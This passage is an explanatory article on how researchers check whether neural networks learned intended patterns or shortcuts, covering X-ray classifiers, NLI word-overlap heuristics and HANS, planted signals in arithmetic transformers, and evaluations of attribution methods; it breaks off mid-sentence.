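# Checking whether a neural network has learned the intended patterns in its training data

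## Why accurate predictions do not show what a network has learned

A neural network is a computer program that makes predictions by running its input through a long calculation, using a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers, changing them little by little until the predictions match a collection of examples. The network's makers usually want it to learn a particular regularity, called the intended pattern, such as the signs of disease in an X-ray or the grammar of a language. But the examples often contain other regularities that predict just as well. A shortcut is an unintended regularity that works on the training data but fails when conditions change. Both the intended pattern and a shortcut can produce accurate predictions, so researchers need other evidence to tell which one a network has learned. Much of their work concerns sequence models, which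 are networks that take items in order, such as words, chess moves or DNA letters, and predict the next item or a label.

The problem is older than computers. In 1904, a horse named Hans was famous in Berlin for tapping out answers to sums with his hoof. A commission of thirteen people found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer, and reported the results in *Clever Hans* (1907). Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present did. To test addition, two men each whispered a number into the horse's ear without hearing the other's. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew both numbers. In tests with large blinders, he answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

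Pfungst eventually found the cue. Questioners bent forward slightly after asking, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the expected number, the questioners unknowingly jerked their heads up a tiny amount, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then gave the cue on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14 times. Earlier tests had shown that Hans could not add, and this one showed that he was responding to the questioner's movements.

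Machine learning researchers now use the term "Clever Hans effect" for models that succeed through a shortcut. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes one such model, an image classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health, and tested it on X-rays from Indiana. The performance measure was the AUC, the chance that the network scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training systems, but 0.815 on those from Indiana.

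The likely reason is the difference in pneumonia rates, which were 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at any X-ray, gives an AUC of 0.861. The hospital was also easy to detect. Another network identified it for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two systems, partly from the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Zech and colleagues then set the pneumonia rates themselves. With 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap widened when only the rates changed, which is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

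*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examines a more extreme case. Developers of several COVID-19 detectors had taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues trained a network in this way. Its AUC was 0.992 on held-out X-rays from the same sources but 0.76 on X-rays from other hospitals. They then took the small markers that label a patient's left or right side and swapped them between images. In one X-ray from a patient without COVID-19, a marker from a positive image raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one half. Random patches of the same size seldom had so large an effect. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) reports that some other COVID-19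 classifiers performed just as well when researchers covered the lungs in the images.

More careful data collection helps only partly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in one public COVID-19 collection, but none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Yet when DeGrave and colleagues took positive and negative images from a single Spanish region, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 at other hospitals.

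### What a network is, and why it is hard to read

A network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 1.5 and −0.5, a unit computes 3 − 1.5 and passes on 1.5. Researchers call these outputs activations or, in some designs, hidden states. They change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

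Training usually starts from random weights. The procedure runs some examples through the network, measures how far the predictions are from the right answers, and calculates for each weight whether raising or lowering it slightly would have reduced the error. It adjusts all the weights accordingly and repeats this with more examples, often millions of times. For many sequence models, the right answer is the next item in the sequence (next-token prediction), so nobody has to label the data by hand. The procedure only reduces the error, and it has access to the intended pattern only through the examples.

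Most sequence models have one of two designs. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and updates a single list of numbers, its hidden state, using the old state and the new item: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). Whatever it retains about the past has to fit into that list. A transformer keeps separate activations for every position in the sequence. At each layer, an operation called attention adds to each position a weighted mixture of the activations at other positions (only earlier ones, if the model predicts the next item). A "not" forty words back can therefore affect a prediction directly, without being carried through forty updates. Anyone examining a recurrent network has one state to look at per step, while in a transformer the relevant information could be at any layer and position.

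People often call a trained network a black box, even though anyone who has the file can print every weight and activation. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes the training procedure, which is transparent and which students in a first course often program themselves, from the trained network, which is opaque because nobody can survey all the factors that govern its behaviour. The pneumonia network had 6,963,081 parameters (the weights and similar adjustable numbers), none of which came with a description of its role. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers only need to design the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms that result from it.

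*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) goes further and holds that one cannot know which algorithm a network implements, because the algorithm develops during training. That seems too strong, since researchers have worked out the algorithms of a few small networks, including some that add numbers. Still, one can learn little about a network's algorithm just from having access to the numbers inside it.

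### Two rules with the same score

The usual safeguard is a held-out test, in which developers set part of the data aside before training and then measure the network's accuracy on it. This detects a network that has merely memorised its examples, but it can easily miss one that relies on a shortcut, because the held-out examples come from the same source and contain the same shortcut.

Suppose a network is meant to learn addition from pairs of numbers labeled with their sums, but the second number in every pair happens to be twice the first. For example, (2, 4) is labeled 6 and (5, 10) is labeled 15. One network learns to add the two numbers, while another learns to triple the first and ignore the second. Both output 21 for the held-out pair (7, 14). More held-out pairs from the same source would not distinguish the networks, because the two rules give the same result whenever the second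 number is twice the first. Distinguishing them requires a pair without that relationship, such as (2, 5), for which adding gives 7 and tripling gives 6.

A held-out test estimates the average error E[ℓ(f(x), y)] over examples from the training source, where f is the network's rule, y is the right answer for input x, and ℓ measures the error on one example. If f and another rule g give the same output for every x from that source, their average errors are equal, however large the test. Real data rarely follow a pattern without exception. But if one pair in a hundred breaks the doubling pattern, the tripling rule still scores 99%, and few developers would suspect from that score that the network had not learned addition.

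When several rules fit the data, which one a network learns depends on the learner's inductive bias, meaning the kind of rule it tends to adopt, and partly on luck. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many different networks with about equally good held-out scores. A network that has learned the intended pattern can score just as well as the others, but nothing in the process ensures that training will produce it. In the pneumonia case, by contrast, training favoured relying on the hospital because doing so raised the held-out score.

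D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A one-day illness with β = 1.3 and a ten-day illness with β = 0.4 both grow at 0.3 per day and fit the early counts equally well. But in a city of one million, the model gives a peak of about 29,000 people infected at once for the one-day illness and about 403,000 for the ten-day illness.

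The same thing happens in full-sized networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the starting weights. Their accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and the standard score did not reliably predict which networks would do better. The spread can be much wider in text. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained one language model 100 times. Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on the usual test, but from 0% to 66.2% on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, where word overlap is a misleading shortcut. A finding about one trained network may therefore not hold for another from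 the same training process.

### Encoded, used, generalises

Saying that a network "has learned" a pattern can mean at least three things. Its activations may encode the pattern, so that someone could recover it from them. The network may use the pattern, so that its output depends on that information. The pattern may generalise, so that the network's predictions still follow it on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from the training data.

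Zech and colleagues found that the hospital accounted for more of the variation in the features a network had computed from the X-rays than pneumonia did. This is evidence that the features encoded the hospital, but a network can encode information that doesn't affect its output. The experiment with altered pneumonia rates is better evidence that a network uses a cue. The marker swaps by DeGrave and colleagues are stronger still, because they changed the suspected cue directly.

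To test whether a network encodes a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, researchers can train a small model called a probe to read that property from the network's activations. A probe's success does not show that the network uses the property. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) calls extractability a necessary but not a sufficient condition for use. Success may not even show that the network encodes the property, since a powerful probe might work it out from surface cues. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a continuing debate about whether researchers should therefore stick to simple probes.

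Attribution gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to one prediction. These scores are evidence of which parts the network uses, but not of what it uses within them. When DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps of such scores, the maps highlighted both the lungs and the side markers, but a bright patch over the lungs does not show what about the lungs mattered. Attribution tools have also missed shortcuts that researchers planted.

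An intervention deliberately changes a network's activations to test whether its output changes as predicted, for example by setting some activations to zero or copying them from a run on a different input. Pfungst's false total of 14 came from the same kind of test, applied to a head movement instead of activations. Interventions give the most direct evidence that a network uses a property, but the results need careful interpretation. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) notes that if accuracy holds after a property is removed, the network did not need that property for the task, but a fall in accuracy does not establish that it did. Copying activations also assumes that the copy does not activate parts of the network that would otherwise stay dormant, which *Position* (2026) lists among the field's unstated assumptions.

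A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned list. Researchers then try to name each feature by checking which inputs activate it, so the method can reveal encoded patterns that nobody had thought to probe for. The names remain guesses until someone tests them, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accepts a feature as scientifically useful only when an intervention supports the interpretation.

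Finding out whether a pattern generalises requires separate tests on unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour and colleagues describe several kinds of these "stress tests". A developer can compare accuracy across subgroups, collect data from a new source, or change one detail of an input that should not affect the output and check whether it does. DeGrave and colleagues warn that a network can do well at a new hospital and still rely on a shortcut. If COVID-19 is more common in one sex at both hospitals, a network that can detect a patient's sex from the X-ray can use that shortcut at both. Likewise, new number pairs are a useful test only if the second number is not twice the first.

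## Sentence-pair classifiers that relied on word overlap

In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier judges whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. It chooses one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, contradiction if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely false, and neutral if the hypothesis might be true. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". The intended pattern is a relation between the meanings of the two sentences. In 2018 and 2019, researchers found that the leading classifiers of the time relied on simpler clues, such as whether the sentences shared words.

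### Guessing the label from one sentence

Much of the training data came from crowd workers, people paid online for small tasks. For two widely used English datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, each worker read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Although the labels describe how a hypothesis relates to its premise, and the classifier was not given the premise, it scored 67.0% on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

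The workers' writing habits had revealed the labels. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The contradictory hypothesis is that she is not taking money for her sticks. The neutral one adds a purpose, that she is helping to provide for her family, and the entailed one is only that there are at least three people on a loading dock. Workers could quickly produce the required sentence by adding "not", inventing a reason or leaving out details. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their sample answers for a premise about two dogs in a field included the words "animals outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

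Gururangan and colleagues scored each word by log [p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label))] to find the words that gave away the label. The score is zero if the word and the label are unrelated, and positive if they occur together more often than chance. "Animal" and "outdoors" scored highly for entailment. The top words for contradiction included "nobody", "no" and "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes a MultiNLI training set in which only 1,521 of 206,175 examples are entailments with a negation word, so a classifier loses very little accuracy by never choosing entailment when it detects one.

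Researchers call such clues annotation artifacts, and many datasets have them. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets. On clinical sentences, *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) reports a score of 62.6 for such a classifier, against a baseline of 33.3. *IndoNLI* (2021) offers some evidence that the artifacts come from how people write the hypotheses. In its Indonesian data, the three words most typical of contradiction were all negations in hypotheses written by ordinary workers, but only one of the top three was a negation in those written by experts. But the experts may have had other habits that a classifier trained on the ordinary workers' sentences would not detect.

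Even if the data contains a clue, a classifier that sees both sentences may not rely on it, so Gururangan and colleagues split the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three classifiers that used both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. This gap is consistent with reliance on artifacts, but the hard examples could also be harder for other reasons. Simply deleting the easy examples from the training data would not solve the problem, because removing every contradiction containing "no", for example, would make the word a sign of the other two labels.

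### The HANS challenge set

Word overlap is a clue that a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contained only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that classifiers had learned to treat overlap as a sign of entailment, and built a challenge set called HANS to test this. A challenge set consists of test examples on which the intended pattern and a suspected shortcut give different answers. HANS targets three rules of thumb. For each rule, the table gives a sentence pair that breaks it and the accuracy of BERT, a transformer that McCoy and colleagues trained on MultiNLI after it had already learned from a large amount of text.

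| Rule of thumb | Premise and hypothesis that break it | BERT, entailed pairs | BERT, non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: any hypothesis made of the premise's words is true | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence: any unbroken run of words from the premise is true | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
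| Constituent: any complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause, is true | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

The MultiNLI training data mostly supported these rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that supported the overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contained a negation and the hypothesis did not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier could label those correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the overlap rule.

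To build HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but the premise entails it in exactly half the pairs, so word overlap doesn't help predict the right answer. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any order, to avoid hypotheses like "The book read the student", which a classifier could reject as implausible. Where a template depended on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each relevant construction.

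BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test but averaged about 55% over the six HANS categories. The scores for each category show that it labelled nearly every pair as entailment, rather than guessing between two labels as the average might suggest. Three older classifiers did the same, and none of them scored above 14% in any non-entailed category. BERT got every simple subject-object swap wrong, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Yet earlier work had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT probably had this information, but that training on MultiNLI had not taught it to use the information for inference.

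The difficulty of the sentences in HANS would not alone explain why the classifiers' errors nearly all go in one direction. People also find the sentences hard. Ninety-five online participants averaged 76% on a sample of them, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the online participants did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%).

This one-sidedness makes a challenge set persuasive. A classifier that was confused by unusual sentences would score near 50% in every category, whereas one that followed the overlap rule would score near 100% on entailed pairs and near 0% on the rest. The method is limited because researchers have to guess the shortcut before they can build the test, and the result concerns only that shortcut. A classifier that passed HANS could still treat "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. The three rules are also nested, so a failure leaves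 some doubt about which one the classifier followed. For example, the overlap rule would produce the same errors on the constituent pairs as the constituent rule, because a clause is also a run of words.

Counterfactual test pairs require a less specific guess about what the classifier relies on. Researchers edit an existing test example just enough to change the correct label, then check whether the classifier's answer changes too. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) cites accuracy drops of 10–25% on such examples. These tests can catch a classifier that ignores the decisive words, but a wrong answer does not show which other words it relied on.

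### Adding the missing examples

McCoy and colleagues tested whether the classifiers failed on HANS because MultiNLI contained too few suitable examples, rather than because they were incapable of learning the right rule. They added 30,000 new pairs made from the HANS templates to the training set, about 8% of its original size. BERT then scored 100% in all six categories, and its MultiNLI accuracy barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. The oldest type of classifier in the study still scored only 26% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, because it ignores word order and so cannot distinguish "The doctor paid the actor" from "The actor paid the doctor".

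To test whether BERT had just memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, leaving out six templates each time. Accuracy on swapped subjects and objects rose from 0% to 100% even when the added data contained no swaps. But when the added data included passives with only one label, entailed or non-entailed, BERT got every passive with the other label wrong. It had probably learned a new shortcut, giving all passive premises the same label. On a separate dataset of comparisons ("X is not more nasty than Y"), the added data raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

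The reply is right about the cause. BERT could learn a better rule when the data required one, and the original data did not. This fits the wide spread in scores on swapped pairs among the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy, Min and Linzen trained. But the original network had still learned the shortcut. The reply also suggests that developers who add examples to fix one shortcut need to check those examples for others.

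### Shortcut tests in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods rely less on a researcher guessing which patterns to test. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026, *UNMASK*) had a language model read unlabelled MultiNLI examples and propose superficial patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair. They kept the patterns that predicted a label in one part of the data and again in another. A language model then edited examples to remove each pattern without changing the correct label, and they measured whether the classifier became less likely to choose the label that the pattern had predicted.

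The method found overlap and negation without being told about them. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical checks, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, multiplied the odds of its label by about ten, yet neither network passed the test for relying on it. A strong clue in the data is therefore a poor guide to what a network uses. The method has blind spots too. It cannot find a shortcut that nobody can write as a simple check on the text, such as a topic or style, and an edit may change more than the intended pattern. (Whether explanation tools can find shortcuts unaided is a separate question.)

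Ravuru and Srivastava also measured overall HANS accuracy, which was about 52% for BERT and 74% for RoBERTa before any correction. But in detecting toxic comments, RoBERTa's lowest accuracy for any combination of label and demographic group was 55.7%, compared with 59.0% for BERT. More extensive pretraining had weakened the overlap shortcut but not the one in toxic comment detection. The overlap shortcut still appears in newer experiments. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports baseline models that labelled 94.7% of HANS pairs as entailment.

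Current large language models are much better at the task. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested whether models could judge if arguments were logically valid, and also recorded whether the conclusions were believable. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers matched validity in 99.6% of cases and believability in 51.7%, so it was evidently not relying on believability. The small Llama 3.2 3B's answers matched believability more often than validity, by 14.5 percentage points.

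On ordinary sentence pairs, even cheap models now score close to humans. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) tests NLI in Hebrew, where GPT-5.4 mini scored 73.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 79.9%, compared with 82.9% and 89.1% for two human annotators. Dataset builders now routinely check for artifacts. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 41–42% on the new Hebrew data, where chance is 33%, and up to 58% on an older Hebrew dataset. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that guessing from word overlap gives 54.1% accuracy on its normal set and 39.7% on its hard set.

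Large models can score better and still use shortcuts. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that they usually did better on metaphorical sentence pairs with more word overlap, though the pairs with less overlap may also have been harder in other ways. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues tested a less obvious clue, the sequence of parts of speech in a sentence. They trained OLMo-2 models on facts written with a different sentence structure for each subject area. The largest model completed 94% of facts correctly in the usual structure, but 40% when the researchers put the same names into a structure from another area. Within an area, replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference (93%).

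Models without this special training gave weaker and more varied results. On an NLI test, changing to another area's structure lowered OLMo-2-7B's score from 61% to 46%, but Llama 4 Maverick's only from 84% to 81%. Shaib and colleagues also describe a model that answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The losses from changing the structure are better evidence of a shortcut than this answer, because "France" is a reasonable guess for any garbled question about Paris.

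### Planted signals in written-out calculations

Researchers can never be sure they have listed every clue in real text. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* by choosing which clues to put in the data. They trained small transformers to evaluate expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. For add(square(double(2)), 1), doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is shortened to 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

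Yang and colleagues compared two kinds of network. A chain-of-thought network writes all its steps in one long text and can refer back to any of them. A recursive network starts a new text for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. Both had the same six-layer design and were trained on the same expressions, in calculations of at most 595 tokens (words and symbols). Both were almost perfect on new calculations within that limit. On calculations between one and a half and two times as long, the recursive network scored 99.6% and the chain-of-thought network 14.2%. This shows that the chain-of-thought network had not learned a general method, but not what it had learned instead.

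The researchers planted the signals to answer that. In one experiment, the expression was add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a calculation with result z. During training, they chose Y so that the answer always equalled z. If z is 3, squaring twice gives 81, which becomes 1, and Y is 2, so the answer is 3. A network could get this answer by doing the whole calculation or by copying z from an earlier step. For the out-of-distribution test, they chose a new Y. With Y = 5, the correct answer is 6, but copying still gives 3. The recursive network could not copy z because its final step contains only the 1, which could have come from a z of 1, 3, 7 or 9.

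Yang and colleagues then measured the shortcut rate, the share of out-of-distribution examples on which the chain-of-thought network gave the answer that the planted signal predicted. They ran six such experiments, with 300 test examples of each kind. All sums in the table keep only the last digit.

| Planted signal | Chain of thought, in distribution | Chain of thought, out of distribution | Shortcut rate | Recursive, in distribution | Recursive, out of distribution |
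|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a deep inner calculation | 100.0% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 100.0% | 87.3% |
| Number hidden in an intermediate step | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 90.3% | 86.0% |
| Sum of the first three inner results | 100.0% | 10.3% | 88.0% | 99.7% | 95.7% |
| Sum of the last three inner results | 100.0% | 1.0% | 79.7% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Sum of the positions of inner results equal to 0 | 100.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% | 100.0% | 97.0% |
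| Whether the answer falls at an odd or even position | 100.0% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 100.0% | 99.7% |

In the first five experiments, the shortcut rate is stronger evidence than low accuracy alone, because the answer is a digit and unrelated errors would match the signal only about one time in ten. The last experiment has only two possible answers, so every error matches the signal automatically. The evidence in that case is that accuracy fell far below 50%, as it did for BERT on HANS.

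Yang and colleagues explain the results by a preference for simpler rules. They define a shortcut as a rule r that agrees with the intended rule f* on all the training inputs but has a shorter description, |r| < |f*|. A learner that always picks the shortest rule consistent with its data will choose r over f*. They also prove that a chain-of-thought transformer can carry out the recursive method with only a constant-factor increase in parameters, so the design does not rule out the right method. Real training does not literally search for the shortest rule, but the explanation is consistent with the results.

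Separating the subproblems protects a network only against clues outside them, so Yang and colleagues left out some variants. In one, the value passed back to the final step was enough to work out the hidden z, so a recursive network could learn the same shortcut.

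## Explanation tools tested on networks with planted shortcuts

Yang and colleagues planted signals in their data to find out what networks had learned. Researchers also plant signals to test explanation tools, which are methods for finding out what a network relies on. They build or train a network known to rely on a certain cue, apply the tool, and check whether it identifies that cue.

Without a planted shortcut to test against, it is hard to tell a correct explanation from one that merely looks plausible. The user would have to compare the explanation with how the network really works, which the user doesn't know. Yilun Zhou, who studies these methods, calls this circular in MIT News' *Explained*. The tools also disagree. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, applied four common methods to one classifier's judgement of a sentence from a film review.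 One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, two gave it the lowest, and one put it in the middle. A developer checking whether the classifier relied on actors' names would not know which method to trust.

### How attribution methods produce a score

Attribution methods differ in how they score the parts of an input, as a toy network shows. Let x₁ be 1 if a sentence contains "no" and 0 otherwise, and define x₂ the same way for "never". The network outputs f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), so either word alone produces the maximum output of 1. Suppose a sentence contains both words.

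The simplest method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Here x₁ + x₂ is 2, well above the cap of 1, so a slight change to either input leaves the output at 1, and both words score 0. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the input's value, which also gives 0. Occlusion removes one word at a time and measures how far the output falls. Both words score 0 again, because the remaining word keeps the output at 1. These zeros correctly indicate that neither word is necessary by itself, but a user could easily conclude that the network ignores both.

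Integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this by starting from a baseline x′, such as a sentence with neither word. It moves in small steps from the baseline to the real input x and averages the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each is 1 until they reach ½, where the output hits its cap, and 0 after that. The average gradient is ½, so each word scores ½. As *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. In this example, that difference is 1.

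LIME deletes random sets of words, records the network's output for each altered sentence, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The toy network outputs 1 if either or both words are present and 0 if neither is. If all four combinations count equally, the best fit is 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, so each word again scores ½. In practice, LIME gives more weight to versions of the sentence that are closer to the original.

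A score of ½ does not identify the rule the network uses. Integrated gradients and LIME would give this sentence the same scores if the network computed (x₁ + x₂)/2, although removing one word would then halve the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that integrated gradients does not address interactions between inputs or the network's logic.

### Networks with weights set by hand

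The most certain way to know how a network works is to choose its weights. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) does this for four LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with "gates" that control what they store, erase and output. One network decides whether a string has more a's than b's, using a single unit that adds about 0.46 for each a and subtracts the same amount for each b. Two others look for an a before a b, a b before a c, a c before a d or a d before a c, with any letters in between. One of these uses seven counters, and the other imitates a finite automaton, a machine whose next state depends only on its current state and the next letter. The fourth network reads brackets and predicts which kind must close next. All four solve their tasks perfectly.

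Hao tested the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation. The last method divides the output score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this layer by layer back to the input. On the a's and b's, only gradient × input and integrated gradients fully matched the known mechanism, with positive scores for a's and negative ones for b's. The plain gradient gave every letter zero because Hao represented each letter by several numbers and summed their gradients, which always cancelled in this network. Relevance propagation gave zero to any opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's, because the counter had returned to zero.

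The string "aacb" contains an a before a b, so the two a's and the b are the relevant letters. For the counter network, occlusion and gradient × input gave both a's a score of zero, because either one is enough, as with the two words in the toy example. For the automaton network, the plain gradient, gradient × input and relevance propagation highlighted only the last letter. Occlusion failed there because blanking out a letter reset the network to its starting state, so the score depended on whether the rest of the string would have produced the same answer by itself. For the bracket network, all three gradient-based methods gave zero everywhere because its units were saturated, meaning so close to their limits that slight changes in the input had no effect, but relevance propagation highlighted the correct bracket.

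Hao also deleted the highest-scoring letter from a string, recalculated the scores and repeated this until none of the letter patterns remained. A better method needs fewer deletions. The table gives the share of letters deleted from each string, averaged over 100 random strings.

| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
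| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Relevance propagation | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |

The two networks classify every string identically, yet integrated gradients was nearly perfect on one and close to random on the other. Someone examining a trained network would not know which of the two it resembled. But Hao's weights pushed many units' activations to their limits, and trained networks may be less extreme. These results are therefore better evidence that the methods can fail than of how often they fail.

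### Shortcuts planted in training text

Bastings and colleagues tested trained networks. They took three datasets (short sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews and online comments labelled for toxicity) and enlarged each by 20% with examples containing made-up words. In one version, one made-up word determined the label. In another, it did so only if a second made-up word was also present. In a third, the order of two made-up words determined the label.

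They then confirmed that the networks had learned the shortcuts. On test examples where only the made-up words predicted the label, every network trained with a shortcut scored at least 99.7%, while networks trained on the original data scored 50%. The table shows, for each of four methods, the share of the top-scoring words in the short sentences that belonged to the shortcut. It counts the top word for the single-word shortcut and the top two words for the others.

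| Network and method | Single word | Word plus context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient | 95% | 50% | 51% |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 100% | 76% | 92% |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 100% | 87% | 71% |
| LSTM, LIME | 100% | 84% | 85% |
| BERT, gradient | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| BERT, gradient × input | 29% | 58% | 31% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 71% | 58% | 71% |
| BERT, LIME | 98% | 88% | 77% |

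The plain gradient worked best on BERT, although it was the worst method in Hao's tests. The difference is partly due to how each word's gradient, which is a list of numbers, was reduced to one score. Using the length of the list (the square root of the sum of squares) found 87–100% of the shortcut words in BERT across all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Averaging the numbers found only 34–46%, probably because positive and negative numbers cancelled, as they did in Hao's counting network. The results of integrated gradients also depended on the baseline. On BERT's single-word shortcut, it found 71% with a baseline of "mask" symbols and 29% with a baseline of zeros.

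A method that works on one network and one kind of cue may therefore fail on another. These shortcuts were also all specific words, which highlighting can show. A shortcut such as word overlap, which HANS tests, would be much harder to recognise from highlighted words.

### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether explanations help a user who, unlike Bastings and colleagues, does not already know the shortcut. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds, and gave the images in one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as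 reliant if more than 85% of these predictions switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

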